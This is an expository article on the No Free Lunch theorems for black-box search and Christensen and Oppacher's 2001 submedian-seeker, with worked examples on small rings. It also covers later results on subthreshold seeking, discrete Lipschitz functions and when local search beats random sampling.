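# Christensen and Oppacher's searchable functions and the limits of the No Free Lunch theorems

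## The No Free Lunch theorems and when they hold, 1995 to 2001

The No Free Lunch (NFL) theorems are mathematical results about search, the task of finding a good item in a large collection by trying items one after another. The best known concerns programs that look for a function's lowest value and learn about the function only by trying inputs. Every such program has the same average performance over all possible functions on a finite set of inputs, so none beats trying inputs in random order. Wolpert and Macready gave the first proof in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, a 1995 Santa Fe Institute report. Some researchers concluded that no general-purpose search method can be much good, and people later cited the theorem in arguments about general intelligence. In 2001 Steffen Christensen and Franz Oppacher asked which functions a program can still search well, and proposed a measure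 of structure and a simple algorithm that uses that structure.

### Search through a black box

The search space $X$ is the set of candidate solutions, such as delivery routes, machine settings, or strings of bits. The objective function $f$ gives each point of $X$ a value from a set $Y$, and lower values are better throughout. Both sets are finite. This restriction is weaker than it sounds because a digital computer represents every number with a fixed count of bits, as Wolpert and Macready (1997) observe in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. There are $|Y|^{|X|}$ possible objective functions, so ten points and two values allow 1,024.

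A black-box search learns about $f$ only by evaluating points. It picks a point, receives its value, and picks the next point based on all the values so far. Culberson, in the 1996 report *On the Futility of Blind Search*, compares this to a blind man who twists a Rubik's cube and asks a friend after each twist whether he has solved it. Hill descending (move to the lowest neighbouring point, repeat) is a black-box search, and so are evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions and breed new ones from the better members. Branch and bound is not a black-box search because it uses the costs of partial solutions. The baseline for every comparison is random search, which evaluates unvisited points in random order.

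The theorem covers non-repeating searches, which never evaluate the same point twice. Most practical algorithms do revisit points, but the theorem still applies if one counts only distinct evaluations. Radcliffe and Surry (1995), in *Fundamental Limitations on Search Algorithms*, thought that Wolpert and Macready gave revisiting too little attention. Real programs revisit points partly because checking each new point against a full record takes time and memory, and a program that frequently revisits points can do worse than random search, even on average over all functions.

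Finally, a performance measure may depend only on the sequence of values that the search has found. It can be the lowest value after 100 evaluations or the number of evaluations needed to reach the minimum, but it can't be running time. Leaving out running time is a fair simplification when evaluating points takes most of the time, as when each evaluation requires a long simulation, but a poor one when evaluations are fast and the algorithm's own bookkeeping is slow.

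### The theorem and why it is true

For any two searches $a_1$ and $a_2$, any number of evaluations $m$, and any sequence of $m$ values $d_m^y$,

$$\sum_{f} P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_1) \;=\; \sum_{f} P(d_m^y \mid f, m, a_2)$$

where the sum runs over all objective functions from $X$ to $Y$, and $P$ is the probability that the search finds exactly that sequence of values in its first $m$ evaluations of $f$. Since every performance measure depends on the sequence alone, equal sums here mean equal average performance on every measure.

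The reason is that the same number of functions produce a given sequence of values under any search. For a deterministic search to find the values 4, 7, 2 in that order, $f$ must have the value 4 at the algorithm's first point, which is fixed in advance. Finding 4 there determines the second point, where $f$ must have the value 7, and finding 7 determines the third, where $f$ must have the value 2. The sequence fixes $f$ at these three points and leaves its other values free. In general, $|Y|^{|X|-m}$ functions produce a given sequence of length $m$, and this number doesn't depend on the search. A search that visits different points produces the sequence on a different set of functions, but the set has the same size. The result also holds for randomized algorithms. Igel, in *No Free Lunch Theorems*, treats a run of one as a random draw from a list of deterministic searches, and since the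 number is the same for each search, so is the average.

If every function is equally likely, the values already seen carry no information about the values not yet seen. Culberson illustrates this with an adversary who sits inside the black box and has no function in mind. Whenever the search submits a new point, the adversary draws a value at random and writes it down. By the end the adversary has built a complete function. Every function had the same chance of being built, and a cleverer choice of points could not have influenced any of the values.

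So a search that always moves uphill finds low values as quickly, on average, as one that always moves downhill. Average performance is also dismal in absolute terms. Culberson calculated that, among the functions that give every string of $n$ bits a different value, any search finds the minimum within $k$ evaluations on only a fraction $k/2^n$. With 100 bits and a million evaluations, that is about one function in $10^{24}$.

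Two algorithms with equal average performance can still differ on individual functions. Radcliffe and Surry listed all eight functions from three points to the values 0 and 1, and counted how many evaluations three fixed search orders need to reach a minimum. Each order needs 12 in total. Yet the order 2, 3, 1 is faster than the order 1, 2, 3 on three functions and slower on only two. The totals still match because one of the two losses is by a wider margin. Wolpert and Macready wrote in their 1995 abstract that, "loosely speaking", each of two algorithms wins on equally many functions. The qualifier is needed because the theorems guarantee equal averages, which don't require equal numbers of wins.

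### Why the result troubled evolutionary computation

When the theorem appeared, researchers in the field had spent two decades looking for general methods. David Goldberg had argued in a book that traditional optimization works on a narrow class of problems, while robust techniques such as evolutionary algorithms do well across a wide range. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (Sroka, 2026) cites this book as the target of the 1995 report. Proponents often advertised genetic algorithms, the best-known evolutionary method, as needing no prior knowledge of the problem. In conference papers, researchers compared ways of splicing two parent solutions on a handful of test functions and claimed that one was better in general. Culberson wrote that any such claim is false unless it includes a qualification such as "on the functions tested".

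Gregory Rawlins had already warned in 1991, in the preface to a workshop's proceedings, that an algorithm meant to optimize any function cannot be expected to do better than random search across all functions. Whitley and Watson quote the passage in *Complexity Theory and the No Free Lunch Theorem* and credit Wolpert and Macready with the first proof.

Whitley and Watson also report that many researchers were unconcerned by the theorem, because almost all possible functions are patternless, with no description shorter than a complete table of their values, and nobody has a practical reason to optimize those. Other researchers welcomed the theorem as support for their existing belief that good search depends on knowledge of the particular problem.

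Wolpert and Macready anticipated the objection that real problems do not come uniformly from the set of all functions. They replied that the actual distribution might as easily suit one's favourite algorithm badly as well. In their view, the only legitimate defence of an algorithm is to argue for a particular distribution and then show that the algorithm matches it. This position is logically hard to fault, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever recommends an algorithm. However, it does not show how much one has to know about the distribution before some algorithm outperforms the others.

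### Three points

A small example shows how knowledge of the objective function helps a search. The search space has three points, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The objective function is 0 at one point, its minimum, and 1 at the other two, and each point is equally likely to be the minimum. The table gives the number of evaluations needed to reach the minimum.

| Order of search | Minimum at a | Minimum at b | Minimum at c | Average over all three | Average if never at c |
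|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| a, c, b | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| c, b, a | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| random search | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With all three positions possible, every order needs 2 evaluations on average. Adapting the order to the values found doesn't help, since a 1 at the first point leaves the other two positions equally likely. In *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, Igel and Toussaint (2004) give the general average as $(|X|+1)/(n+1)$ when $n$ of the $|X|$ points are optimal, which here is $4/2 = 2$.

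If the minimum cannot be at $c$, the order $a, b, c$ averages 1.5 evaluations, the order $c, b, a$ averages 2.5, and random search still averages 2. The first order still takes three evaluations on the function with its minimum at $c$, but the average no longer includes that function.

The gain and the loss are the same size. Someone who knows that one of the three points is ruled out, but not which one, still averages 2 whatever order they choose. Wolpert and Macready insisted in 1997 that the mere existence of structure in a problem does not justify any particular algorithm. One has to know the structure and build the algorithm around it.

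### Closure under permutation

Reassigning the values of any of the three functions to the points in any order gives one of the three functions. A set $F$ with this property is closed under permutation, meaning that for every $f$ in $F$ and every permutation $\pi$ of $X$, the function $f \circ \pi$ is also in $F$. The set of two functions, which omits the one whose minimum is at $c$, is not closed, because swapping the values at $b$ and $c$ turns the function with its minimum at $b$ into the omitted one.

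Christopher Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley sharpened the NFL theorem in 2001. They proved that all non-repeating black-box searches have the same average performance over a set of functions, on every performance measure, if and only if the set has this symmetry, closure under permutation. The average gives each function equal weight.

The "if" half includes the original theorem, since the set of all functions is closed. Wolpert and Macready came close to it in 1997, when they noted that their result still holds if one averages only over the rearrangements of a fixed ranking of costs. Culberson's adversary also explains this half if, instead of inventing values, it shuffles a fixed deck of them and deals one for each new point. The search can track which values remain but can't influence which comes next.

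Closed sets can be tiny, as the three-point example shows, and their members can be simple. A needle-in-a-haystack function, which is flat except for one low point, can be described very briefly by stating where that point is. All the needle functions on a given space form a closed set, and no search beats random search across that set. Whitley and Watson point out that NFL therefore applies to more than patternless functions. Whether a search can do better than random depends on whether the set as a whole provides information it can use, and a set of simple functions may not.

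Because of the "only if" half, researchers can escape the theorem by showing that the functions of interest do not form a closed set. They no longer have to specify the full distribution of real problems, and McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, remarks that the sharper theorem thus made escape easier. Within months of that theorem, Igel and Toussaint (2001), in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, argued that problem classes met in practice are unlikely to be closed. They considered search spaces in which some points are neighbours and others are not. Suppose the functions of interest never jump from their highest value to their lowest between neighbours. Some rearrangement of a function's values would put those two side by side, producing a function outside the set, so the set is not closed.

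They also counted how many sets of functions are closed. On three points with two values, their formula gives 15 closed sets out of 255 non-empty ones, and the closed share falls towards zero extremely fast on larger spaces. This argument is much weaker than the neighbourhood argument, which doesn't rely on picking a set at random. As Whitley and Watson reply, any particular set of problems, including the one we actually face, is a vanishingly small share of all sets, and nobody chooses practical problems by picking a set at random.

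A later version of the theorem drops the assumption that all functions in the set are equally likely. All searches then perform equally if and only if any two functions that are rearrangements of each other have the same probability. Igel and Toussaint and others proved this independently. In the three-point case, some search orders are better than others if the minimum is more likely to lie at $a$ than at $c$.

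Escaping the theorem guarantees little, and Igel and Toussaint speak of the possibility of a "Free Appetizer". If a set of functions is not closed under permutation, it follows only that some two searches differ on it under some performance measure. In their proof for unequal probabilities, the two searches visit the points in fixed orders, and the measure awards 1 for one exact sequence of values and 0 for anything else. No practitioner would use such a measure. The theorem does not identify the better search or the size of its advantage.

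In 2001, researchers therefore knew from theory when search was hopeless, but much less about when it works. Nearly everyone thinks it sensible to move to the best neighbouring point and foolish to move to the worst, yet some years later Whitley and Watson still called the reason for this a "nagging question" without a good formal answer. The field lacked a property that one could check in a function, together with an algorithm that provably beats random search wherever the property holds. Christensen and Oppacher proposed both in 2001.

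## The 2001 proposal: measuring structure and seeking better-than-median points

Steffen Christensen and Franz Oppacher worked on genetic programming, a branch of evolutionary computation in which the candidate solutions are computer programs. Oppacher and Marcin Pilat wrote a 2004 paper on using it to control robots. In *An Analysis of Koza's Computational Effort Statistic for Genetic Programming* (2002), Christensen and Oppacher studied a measure of how much computation the method needs. Their paper on NFL, *What Can We Learn from No Free Lunch?*, appeared in the proceedings of the 2001 Genetic and Evolutionary Computation Conference, as did the sharpened theorem of Schumacher, Vose and Whitley. Its subtitle describes the paper as "a first attempt" to characterize searchable functions.

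Christensen and Oppacher proposed an algorithm, the submedian-seeker, and showed that it can outperform random search on certain types of functions. Jiang and Chen (2011), in *Free lunches on the discrete Lipschitz class*, consider this more direct than only identifying a set of functions that falls outside the theorem, as many replies to NFL do. A submedian point has a value below the median of all the function's values, which puts it in the better half. Christensen and Oppacher also proposed a statistic for how much structure a function has, and they scored a search by how many submedian points it visits.

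### A statistic with a cut-off

This description of the statistic comes from McDermott, who gives no formula. One ranks the points by value and again by distance, and the statistic is large when many points have the same rank in both lists. Christensen and Oppacher counted a function as structured if its statistic exceeded a threshold they set.

McDermott likens this to fitness distance correlation, the correlation over all points between a point's value and its distance from the minimum. A large positive correlation means values tend to rise with distance, so a search can follow low values towards the minimum. Such functions tend to be easy to search, while those with a large negative correlation tend to be hard or deceptive, although both tendencies have exceptions.

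Suppose five points lie in a row, with the minimum at the left end. If their values from left to right are 0, 3, 5, 8 and 20, every point has the same rank by value as by distance from the minimum, and the correlation between value and distance is 0.92. Reversing the other four values gives 0, 20, 8, 5 and 3. Only the minimum then has matching ranks, and the correlation falls to −0.18. Raising the 20 in the first function to 2,000 lowers the correlation to 0.71 but leaves every rank matched, because ranks don't depend on the size of the gaps between values. McDermott says only that the rank-based statistic has "something of the same meaning" as the correlation.

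The example also shows why the functions above the cut-off are not closed under permutation. Rearranging a function's values changes which value is at which point, but not the distances between points. If the cut-off is three matching ranks, the first function is in the set and its rearrangement is not. Closure fails for any cut-off that admits some function and excludes one of its rearrangements. If the cut-off is low enough for every function to pass, the set contains all functions and NFL applies again.

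The submedian-seeker was meant to turn this escape from NFL into a search that does better, under a measure that someone might care about.

### Counting submedian points

McDermott describes the submedian-seeker as an algorithm that directly exploits the structure the statistic measures. Such algorithms rely on the principle that if values tend to rise with distance from the minimum, a search should try new points close to good points it has already found. For the submedian-seeker, a good point is one whose value is below the median. Whitley and Rowe later allowed other thresholds.

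The scoring rule, taken from Jiang and Chen's account, fixes the number of evaluations in advance and counts how many of the points visited are submedian. Random search provides the baseline. If half of all points are submedian, then on average half of its evaluations land on submedian points, however the values are arranged.

Jiang and Chen admit that the measure "may seem odd", since people usually judge an optimizer by how long it takes to find the best point. They defend it partly because the usual measure is too hard to analyse. Until shortly before they wrote, they knew of no running-time analysis of one basic evolutionary algorithm, even for functions whose values rise steadily with distance from a single minimum. A proof about a more complicated search on a broad class of functions seemed too difficult. They also argue that a search which visits more low points is more likely to find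 a satisfactory one. That is reasonable for someone who needs a good design but not necessarily the best one.

NFL applies to this measure too, though the proof needs one extra step. The score depends on the function's median as well as the values found, and the median differs from one function to another. But rearranging a function's values leaves its median unchanged. Among the rearrangements of a single function, the score therefore depends only on the values found, and every search has the same average score. The set of all functions splits into non-overlapping families of rearrangements, so the averages are also equal over the whole set.

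### Eight points on a ring

The following example simplifies the published algorithm. Eight points lie on a ring. The objective function is 0 at four of them and 1 at the other four, so the median is 0.5 and the four points with value 0 are submedian. The simplified seeker evaluates a random point. If that point is submedian, the seeker evaluates its clockwise neighbour next. Otherwise, it evaluates a random unvisited point. Random search finds 1 submedian point in two evaluations on average.

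How well the seeker does depends on how many separate blocks the submedian points form. With $b$ blocks, the last point of each block has a high clockwise neighbour, which leaves $4-b$ submedian points with a submedian one. The expected number of submedian points in two evaluations is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{4-b}{8} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{4}{7}$$

The first term is the chance that the first point is submedian. The second is the chance that the first point and its clockwise neighbour are both submedian. The third covers the case where the first point is not submedian, which leaves four submedian points among the remaining seven.

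| Blocks | Example (0 is submedian) | Number of functions | Expected submedian points | Compared with random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 8 | 1.16 | +0.16 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 36 | 1.04 | +0.04 |
| 3 | 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 1 | 24 | 0.91 | −0.09 |
| 4 | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 | 2 | 0.79 | −0.21 |

The seeker and random search differ only when the first point is submedian. Random search then has a 3/7 chance of picking another submedian point, since three of the seven remaining points are submedian. The seeker's chance is 3/4 with one block, 1/2 with two, 1/4 with three and zero with four, when the values alternate. The seeker therefore does better than random search with one or two blocks and worse with three or four.

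There are 70 ways to place four zeros on eight points. The seeker wins on 44 of these functions and loses on 26, but its average over all 70 is exactly 1, as NFL requires. Its wins are smaller than its losses, averaging about 0.06 against about 0.10. In the master's thesis *Free Lunch on the Discrete Lipschitz Class*, Jiang (2008) states that under NFL an algorithm does well on exactly as many problems as it does badly on. The ring is a counterexample, as are Radcliffe and Surry's search orders. Jiang and Chen (2011) say only that better performance on some problems is balanced by worse performance on others, which is correct.

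If only the eight single-block functions come up, the seeker averages 1.16 submedian points in two evaluations. If functions with two blocks come up as well, all equally often, it averages 1.06. Neither set is closed under permutation, since moving the zeros can produce the alternating pattern. The advantage is larger on a larger ring. With 1,000 points and one block of 500, the seeker averages about 1.25.

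### Other definitions of structure

McDermott reports that Christensen and Oppacher invited readers to make other definitions of structure precise and use them in the same way, and offers several in response. One of them, locality, says that neighbouring points have more similar values than points picked at random:

$$\mathbb{E}\,|f(x) - f(N(x))| \;<\; \mathbb{E}\,|f(x) - f(y)|$$

Here $N(x)$ is a neighbour of $x$, the points $x$ and $y$ are random, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average.

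On this small ring, checking the locality condition identifies exactly the functions on which the seeker beats random search. The cut-off is the probability that two different points picked at random have different values, which is 4/7, or about 0.57. Neighbours have different values with probability 0.25 when there is one block, 0.5 with two, 0.75 with three and 1 with four. Locality therefore holds for the 44 functions with one or two blocks and fails for the other 26.

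Modularity means that a solution divides into parts that contribute more or less independently to its value, which suits a search that changes one part at a time. McDermott also considers sets in which no function has some particular number of local minima. Such a set is not closed under permutation, so it escapes NFL, but McDermott finds it difficult to say what kind of algorithm would exploit this. Christensen and Oppacher's approach requires such an algorithm, and this definition doesn't yet provide one.

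### Low points and the lowest point

A search can collect submedian points quickly and still be slow to find the minimum. Suppose a ring has 100 points, of which 50 are submedian. Forty-nine of these form a single block, and the remaining one, the minimum, sits alone among high points. A fuller version of the seeker evaluates both neighbours of every submedian point it finds, and picks a random unvisited point when it has no neighbours left to try. It can therefore reach the minimum only by a random pick.

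After 50 evaluations, this seeker has visited about 48 submedian points on average, compared with 25 for random search. But it needs about 75 evaluations on average to find the minimum, compared with 50.5 for random search. The seeker nearly always finds the block first and then works through all of it. McDermott makes a similar trap by taking a well-behaved function and swapping the values of its best and worst points.

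So a theorem about submedian points does not establish that an algorithm will find the minimum quickly, because that depends on the functions. Seeking submedian points did help find the minimum in Jiang and Chen's experiments on random functions whose values at neighbouring points differ by at most a fixed amount. On spaces of 10,000 points, a seeker that used the true median as its threshold found the minimum in 2,038 evaluations on average, compared with 4,973 for random search.

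### Finding the median

That seeker was given the true median, which a black-box search doesn't know and has to estimate from a sample. Jiang and Chen also tested a seeker that began with 100 random points and used their median. It took 2,221 evaluations, about 9% more than the seeker with the true median. On spaces of a million points, the two averaged 229,532 and 229,232 evaluations, a difference of about 0.1%.

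Jiang's thesis explains why so small a sample is enough. Suppose that the estimate may be off by a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all the ranks. It comes out too low only if at least half of the $n$ sampled points fall in the lowest part of the ranking, and each point does so with probability of about $p = 1/2 - \varepsilon$. The same reasoning applies to estimates that are too high. The chance of an error larger than $\varepsilon$ in either direction is then at most

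$$2\,[4p(1-p)]^{n/2}$$

With 100 points and an allowed error of 10% of the ranks, the bound is 0.26, though the actual chance is nearer 0.05. With 2,000 points and an allowed error of 3%, the bound is 0.054. The number of points needed hardly depends on the size of the search space, so the estimate takes up a negligible share of the search on large spaces, but it would use up most of the search on a ring of eight points.

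The calculation assumes that not too many points share a value. In a needle-in-a-haystack function, all points but one share the same value. That value is the median, so the function has only one submedian point. A seeker searches at random until it finds that point and then has no others to find, so it scores the same as random search on every such function.

The structure statistic is harder to estimate than the median. Ranking every point by value requires the complete table of values, and anyone who has that table can read off the minimum. Fitness distance correlation has the same problem, since it requires the position of the minimum. To use such a statistic in practice, one has to argue about a whole class of problems, using knowledge from outside the search. McDermott says one must either show that the property holds for every problem considered, or show it for some and argue that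 they are representative.

### Searchable by which algorithm?

For any single function, some algorithm finds the minimum in one evaluation. If the minimum is at point 57, a search that always starts at point 57 does this. This is true of patternless functions as well as orderly ones. It is consistent with NFL because a set containing only one non-constant function is not closed under permutation. *Bounding the Number of Favorable Functions in Stochastic Search* (Montañez, 2013) gives a single function as an example of a set on which algorithms can differ in performance.

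The term "searchable" is useful only if one first fixes an algorithm and then asks which functions it searches well, because for any function with at least two values, some algorithm beats random search. The submedian-seeker is such a fixed algorithm.

The answer still depends on the choice of algorithm. On the eight-point ring, the seeker does worst on the alternating functions, with an expected result of 0.79. If its rule is changed so that it jumps two places clockwise after a submedian point instead of one, it always lands on another submedian point on these functions, and its expected result rises to 1.29. The alternating functions have plenty of structure, but the original rule handles that kind of structure badly.

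The choice of neighbours matters in the same way. McDermott's example is Onemax, a standard test problem in which the value of a bit string is the number of ones in it. If neighbours are strings that differ in one bit, Onemax is highly structured and easy. With a different definition of neighbour it becomes hard for typical algorithms, and a contrived definition can turn almost any problem into something like Onemax. McDermott responds by assuming that people encode problems in natural ways. He suggests, without developing the idea, that length of description could make "natural" precise, since a contrived set of neighbours takes much longer to describe than "change one bit".

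## Later proofs and tests of the idea, 2003 to 2026

Once the neighbours of each point are defined, many natural restrictions on a set of functions take it outside the NFL theorem. One such restriction limits the jumps between neighbours, and a proof that Igel and Toussaint published in a journal in 2003 covers others. When only some pairs of points are neighbours, some permutation moves two non-neighbours into the places of two neighbours, so a rule about neighbours can hold for one function and fail for a rearrangement of it.

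Another such rule limits the number of local minima, which are points lower than all their neighbours. If the points are strings of $n$ bits and neighbours differ in one bit, a function can have at most $2^{n-1}$ local minima, half of all the points. A parity function, whose value depends only on whether the number of ones is odd or even, reaches this limit because every low point has only high neighbours. The set of all two-valued functions with fewer local minima is not closed under permutation, since rearranging the values of some of its members produces a parity function. A rule can also apply to only part of the solution. If a design has ten settings and only the temperature has a natural order, a rule about neighbouring temperatures can be enough to prevent closure under permutation.

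### Searching around any good point

Whitley, Bush and Rowe (*Subthreshold-Seeking Behavior and Robust Local Search*, 2004) and later Whitley and Rowe (*Subthreshold-Seeking Local Search*, 2006) generalized the submedian-seeker into the subthreshold-seeker, whose threshold can be the median or any lower value. As Jiang and Chen describe it, the algorithm evaluates random points until it finds one with a value below the threshold. It then searches the whole run of consecutive below-threshold points around it before returning to random picks.

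Whitley and Rowe proved that, under certain conditions, a subthreshold seeker beats random search on uniformly sampled polynomials of one variable. It visits more points below the threshold in a fixed number of evaluations, but it needs the threshold value in advance.

The seeker works well on polynomials because a non-constant polynomial of degree $d$ crosses any level at most $d$ times. The points below a threshold therefore lie in at most $\lfloor d/2 \rfloor + 1$ runs, and searching a run wastes at most two evaluations, one past each end. For example, suppose a cubic on 1,000 points has 100 points below the threshold, in two runs of 50. The seeker needs about 10 random evaluations to hit one of them. After about 61 evaluations it has found a full run of 50, while random search has found about 6 points. If the 100 points were isolated from one another, each hit would lead only to two wasted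 evaluations.

Practical algorithms are often bit climbers, which represent a number as a string of bits and change one bit at a time, keeping improvements. In ordinary binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so moving between them takes four changes. A Gray code assigns the strings so that consecutive numbers always differ in one bit. An algorithm is subthreshold-seeking if most of the points it samples are below the threshold. Whitley and colleagues found that using more bits per number can increase this behaviour in a bit climber with a Gray code, but can also reduce exploration.

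Both effects follow from where the neighbours lie. With 10 bits, every change moves the number by at least about a thousandth of its range. With 20 bits, at least half of the possible changes move it by less than that. A search at a low point then has more neighbours that are probably low too, but fewer of its trials reach new areas. A simple modification of the bit climber increased its subthreshold-seeking, and the modified version searched more efficiently and found better solutions on common benchmark problems.

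Stronger assumptions about a function allow much faster search. Whitley, Garrett and Watson report in *Quad Search and Hybrid Genetic Algorithms* that on functions of one variable with a single minimum, a Gray-coded bit climber with $L$ bits reaches the minimum in fewer than $2L^2$ evaluations. With 20 bits, that is fewer than 800 evaluations in a space of about a million points. Their own algorithm, Quad Search, needs at most $2L+2$ evaluations, or 42 for 20 bits. But few practical problems are guaranteed to have a single minimum, so a weaker assumption that covers more functions is also useful.

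### Functions with bounded jumps

Jiang and Chen assumed only that values at neighbouring points are not too different. Let the search space be the points of a connected graph, with an edge between each pair of neighbours, and let the possible values be $0, 1, \ldots, m$. The discrete Lipschitz class contains every function $f$ for which

$$|f(u)-f(v)| \le K \quad\text{whenever } u \text{ and } v \text{ are neighbours.}$$

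The name comes from calculus, where Lipschitz functions have bounded slope. The definition does not limit the number of minima or require the function to have a simple formula.

Some familiar problems meet this condition because the values of neighbouring solutions differ by a limited amount. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. If no link between cities is longer than $K$, and neighbouring tours differ in two links, their lengths differ by at most $2K$. Another example is dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Moving one number to the other group changes each sum by no more than the largest number in the list.

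When $m$ exceeds $K$, NFL holds on the class only if every point is a neighbour of every other. In that case, all the values of a function in the class lie within $K$ of each other, however they are rearranged. Otherwise, some function in the class can be rearranged so that two neighbouring points have values more than $K$ apart. With three points in a row and $K=1$, for example, the function 0, 1, 2 is in the class but its rearrangement 0, 2, 1 is not. If $m$ is no larger than $K$, the rule excludes no functions and NFL holds on the whole class.

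Jiang and Chen extended the subthreshold-seeker to any graph so that it could search these functions. Their version keeps a queue of points to try. When it evaluates a point whose value is at or below its threshold, it adds all of that point's unvisited neighbours to the queue. When the queue is empty, it picks an unvisited point at random.

Their theorem uses two thresholds. The performance threshold defines which points count as good, for example the best 10%, and at most half of the points can count. The seeker's threshold determines when it searches nearby. If this threshold is at least $K$ below the performance threshold, the seeker finds, on average, at least as many good points as random search, for every function in the class and every number of evaluations.

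The proof starts from the fact that every point in the queue has a neighbour at or below the algorithm's threshold. Its own value is at most $K$ higher, which still makes it good. Every evaluation from the queue therefore succeeds, and all the others are random picks, as in random search. One complication remains: a seeker that has already collected more good points has fewer left to find. Suppose there are $N$ points, of which $U$ are good, and a search has found $k$ good points in $L$ evaluations. One more random pick brings the expected total to

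$$k+\frac{U-k}{N-L} \;=\; \frac{U}{N-L}+\frac{N-L-1}{N-L}\,k.$$

The right-hand side never falls as $k$ rises. A lead in good points can shrink through random picks, but it cannot become a deficit.

The seeker is strictly better than random search from the second evaluation through the second-to-last if at least one point is at or below the seeker's own threshold and at least one is not good. In an example with ten points in a row, the values are $K, 2K, \ldots, 10K$ and the best five count as good. With its threshold at $4K$, the seeker finds 1.22 good points on average in two evaluations, compared with 1 for random search. With its threshold at $K$, it finds only 1.06. A threshold that is too low loses most of the advantage, and one below every value makes the seeker equivalent to random search.

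This result is stronger than an average over a class because the guarantee covers each function separately. It therefore also holds for any smaller set of functions within the class, such as travelling salesman problems with bounded links. The user still has to know something about $K$ and the values to expect, but the guarantee holds for any sufficiently low threshold, whereas Whitley and Rowe's result uses one exact value.

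### Timing the search for the minimum

Jiang and Chen ran their experiments on finding the minimum on the simplest graph, a row of points, with functions drawn at random from the class with $K=100$. Their program picked the first value at random, then generated each later value by adding a random whole number between −100 and 100 to the previous one. If a value left the permitted range, the program discarded the whole function and started again, so every function in the class was equally likely to be chosen.

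They drew 2,050 functions at each of three sizes, enough to estimate a success rate to within three percentage points with at least 95% confidence. Each algorithm ran 50 times on each function. One seeker used the true median as its threshold, another used the median of 100 random points, and a third used the mean of 100 random points minus one standard deviation.

| Algorithm | 10,000 points | 100,000 points | 1,000,000 points |
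|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker, true median | 2,038 | 22,913 | 229,232 |
| Seeker, estimated median | 2,221 | 23,171 | 229,532 |
| Seeker, estimated mean minus one standard deviation | 918 | 8,096 | 80,323 |
| Random search | 4,973 | 49,725 | 496,912 |

The table gives the mean number of evaluations needed to find the minimum. The seeker with the lowest threshold beat random search by at least 20% on all 2,050 functions at every size. The seeker with the true median was faster than random search on 2,049, 2,047 and 2,045 functions as the size increased, and at least 20% faster on 2,040, 1,972 and 1,973. The seeker with the estimated median was faster on 2,049, 2,048 and 2,047 functions, and at least 20% faster on 2,037, 1,972 and 1,995.

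A rough calculation explains the times. The minimum is among the points below the threshold, and a seeker that checks them in no particular order finds it about halfway through. With the median as threshold, that is a quarter of the space, close to the observed 23%. With a threshold one standard deviation below the mean, about 16% of the values in a bell-shaped distribution fall below it, and half of that is 8%, the share observed on the two larger spaces.

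So the seeker's time grows in proportion to the size of the space, as it does for random search. Bounded jumps made the search at most five or six times faster, which is useful, but it still needed far more than the few hundred evaluations that suffice when there is a single minimum.

The experiment does not test the theorem directly, because it times the search for the best point, while the theorem concerns the number of good points. The theorem also requires the performance threshold to be no higher than the median and the algorithm's own threshold to be $K$ lower, so setting the algorithm's threshold at the median breaks this condition. A threshold one standard deviation below the mean normally satisfies it when half of the points count as good, because the values of these functions typically vary by thousands. The theorem covers any connected graph, but all the sampled functions were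 one-dimensional, so the times are little guide to spaces where each point has hundreds of neighbours.

### When a neighbour is a better bet than a random point

Wallace (2024), in *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Neighbourhood Search and Local Descent*, quotes Christensen and Oppacher's remark that most supposedly general optimizers have "some sort of hill climbing" at their core. These methods all try small changes to a solution they already have. In an earlier version, *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search*, Wallace (2021) asked when a random neighbour of the current point is more likely to improve on it than a random point from the whole space.

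The answer has two main conditions. The first is that neighbours tend to have similar values. For a current value $k$ and a difference $\delta$, Wallace defines a weight:

$$r(k,\delta)=\frac{\Pr(\text{a neighbour has value } k-\delta \text{ or } k+\delta)}{\Pr(\text{a random point has value } k-\delta \text{ or } k+\delta)}$$

This weight must not rise as $\delta$ grows. The share of better points must also be at least as large among neighbours that differ by $\delta$ as among all points that differ by $\delta$.

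The second condition is that good values become rarer towards the minimum. If the minimum value is 0, each value from $2k$ downwards must be no more common than the one above it. Points that are worse by $\delta$ then outnumber those that are better by $\delta$, usually by a wider margin as $\delta$ grows. A neighbourhood that favours small differences therefore favours those at which the chances of improving and worsening are closest to equal. Wallace proves that if the number of neighbours with exactly the current value is also limited, a random neighbour is at least as likely to be an improvement as a random point is.

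Thinning out is not enough by itself. *The Neighbours' Similar Fitness Property for Local Search* (2020), an earlier paper on the same property, proves that the functions whose good values thin out form a set closed under permutation, because rearranging a function does not change how many points have each value. NFL therefore still holds on that set.

Wallace illustrates the theorem with a logic problem of 50 true-or-false variables and 100 clauses. Each clause is an either-or condition on two variables, and each variable appears in four clauses. The aim is to violate as few clauses as possible, and two assignments are neighbours if they differ in one variable. If the current assignment violates 10 clauses, a random assignment is better with probability 0.000043. Wallace gives the probability that a random neighbour is better as 0.76, which is too high. Wallace counts repairing a clause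 as an increase in violations, and assumes that changing a variable breaks a satisfied clause containing it half the time, when the correct fraction is a third.

The correct figure is about 0.13. Each of the four clauses containing the changed variable has a 0.1 chance of being violated, in which case the change repairs it, and a 0.3 chance of being satisfied by that variable alone, in which case the change breaks it. The change improves the assignment if it repairs more clauses than it breaks, and the figure of 0.13 treats the four clauses as independent. A neighbour is still about 3,000 times as likely as a random assignment to be better, so the errors do not affect the conclusion.

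Wallace also tested the conditions on travelling salesman problems. For 20 random problems with ten cities, a program listed every tour. The shortest tour had length 66, and the most common length was 105. For lengths from 67 to 85, the weight fell as the difference grew, with one exception. In one of the problems taken alone, the weight fell less regularly, but a weaker version of the conditions held and neighbours were still the better choice. With 100 cities, samples of two million tours largely fitted the conditions.

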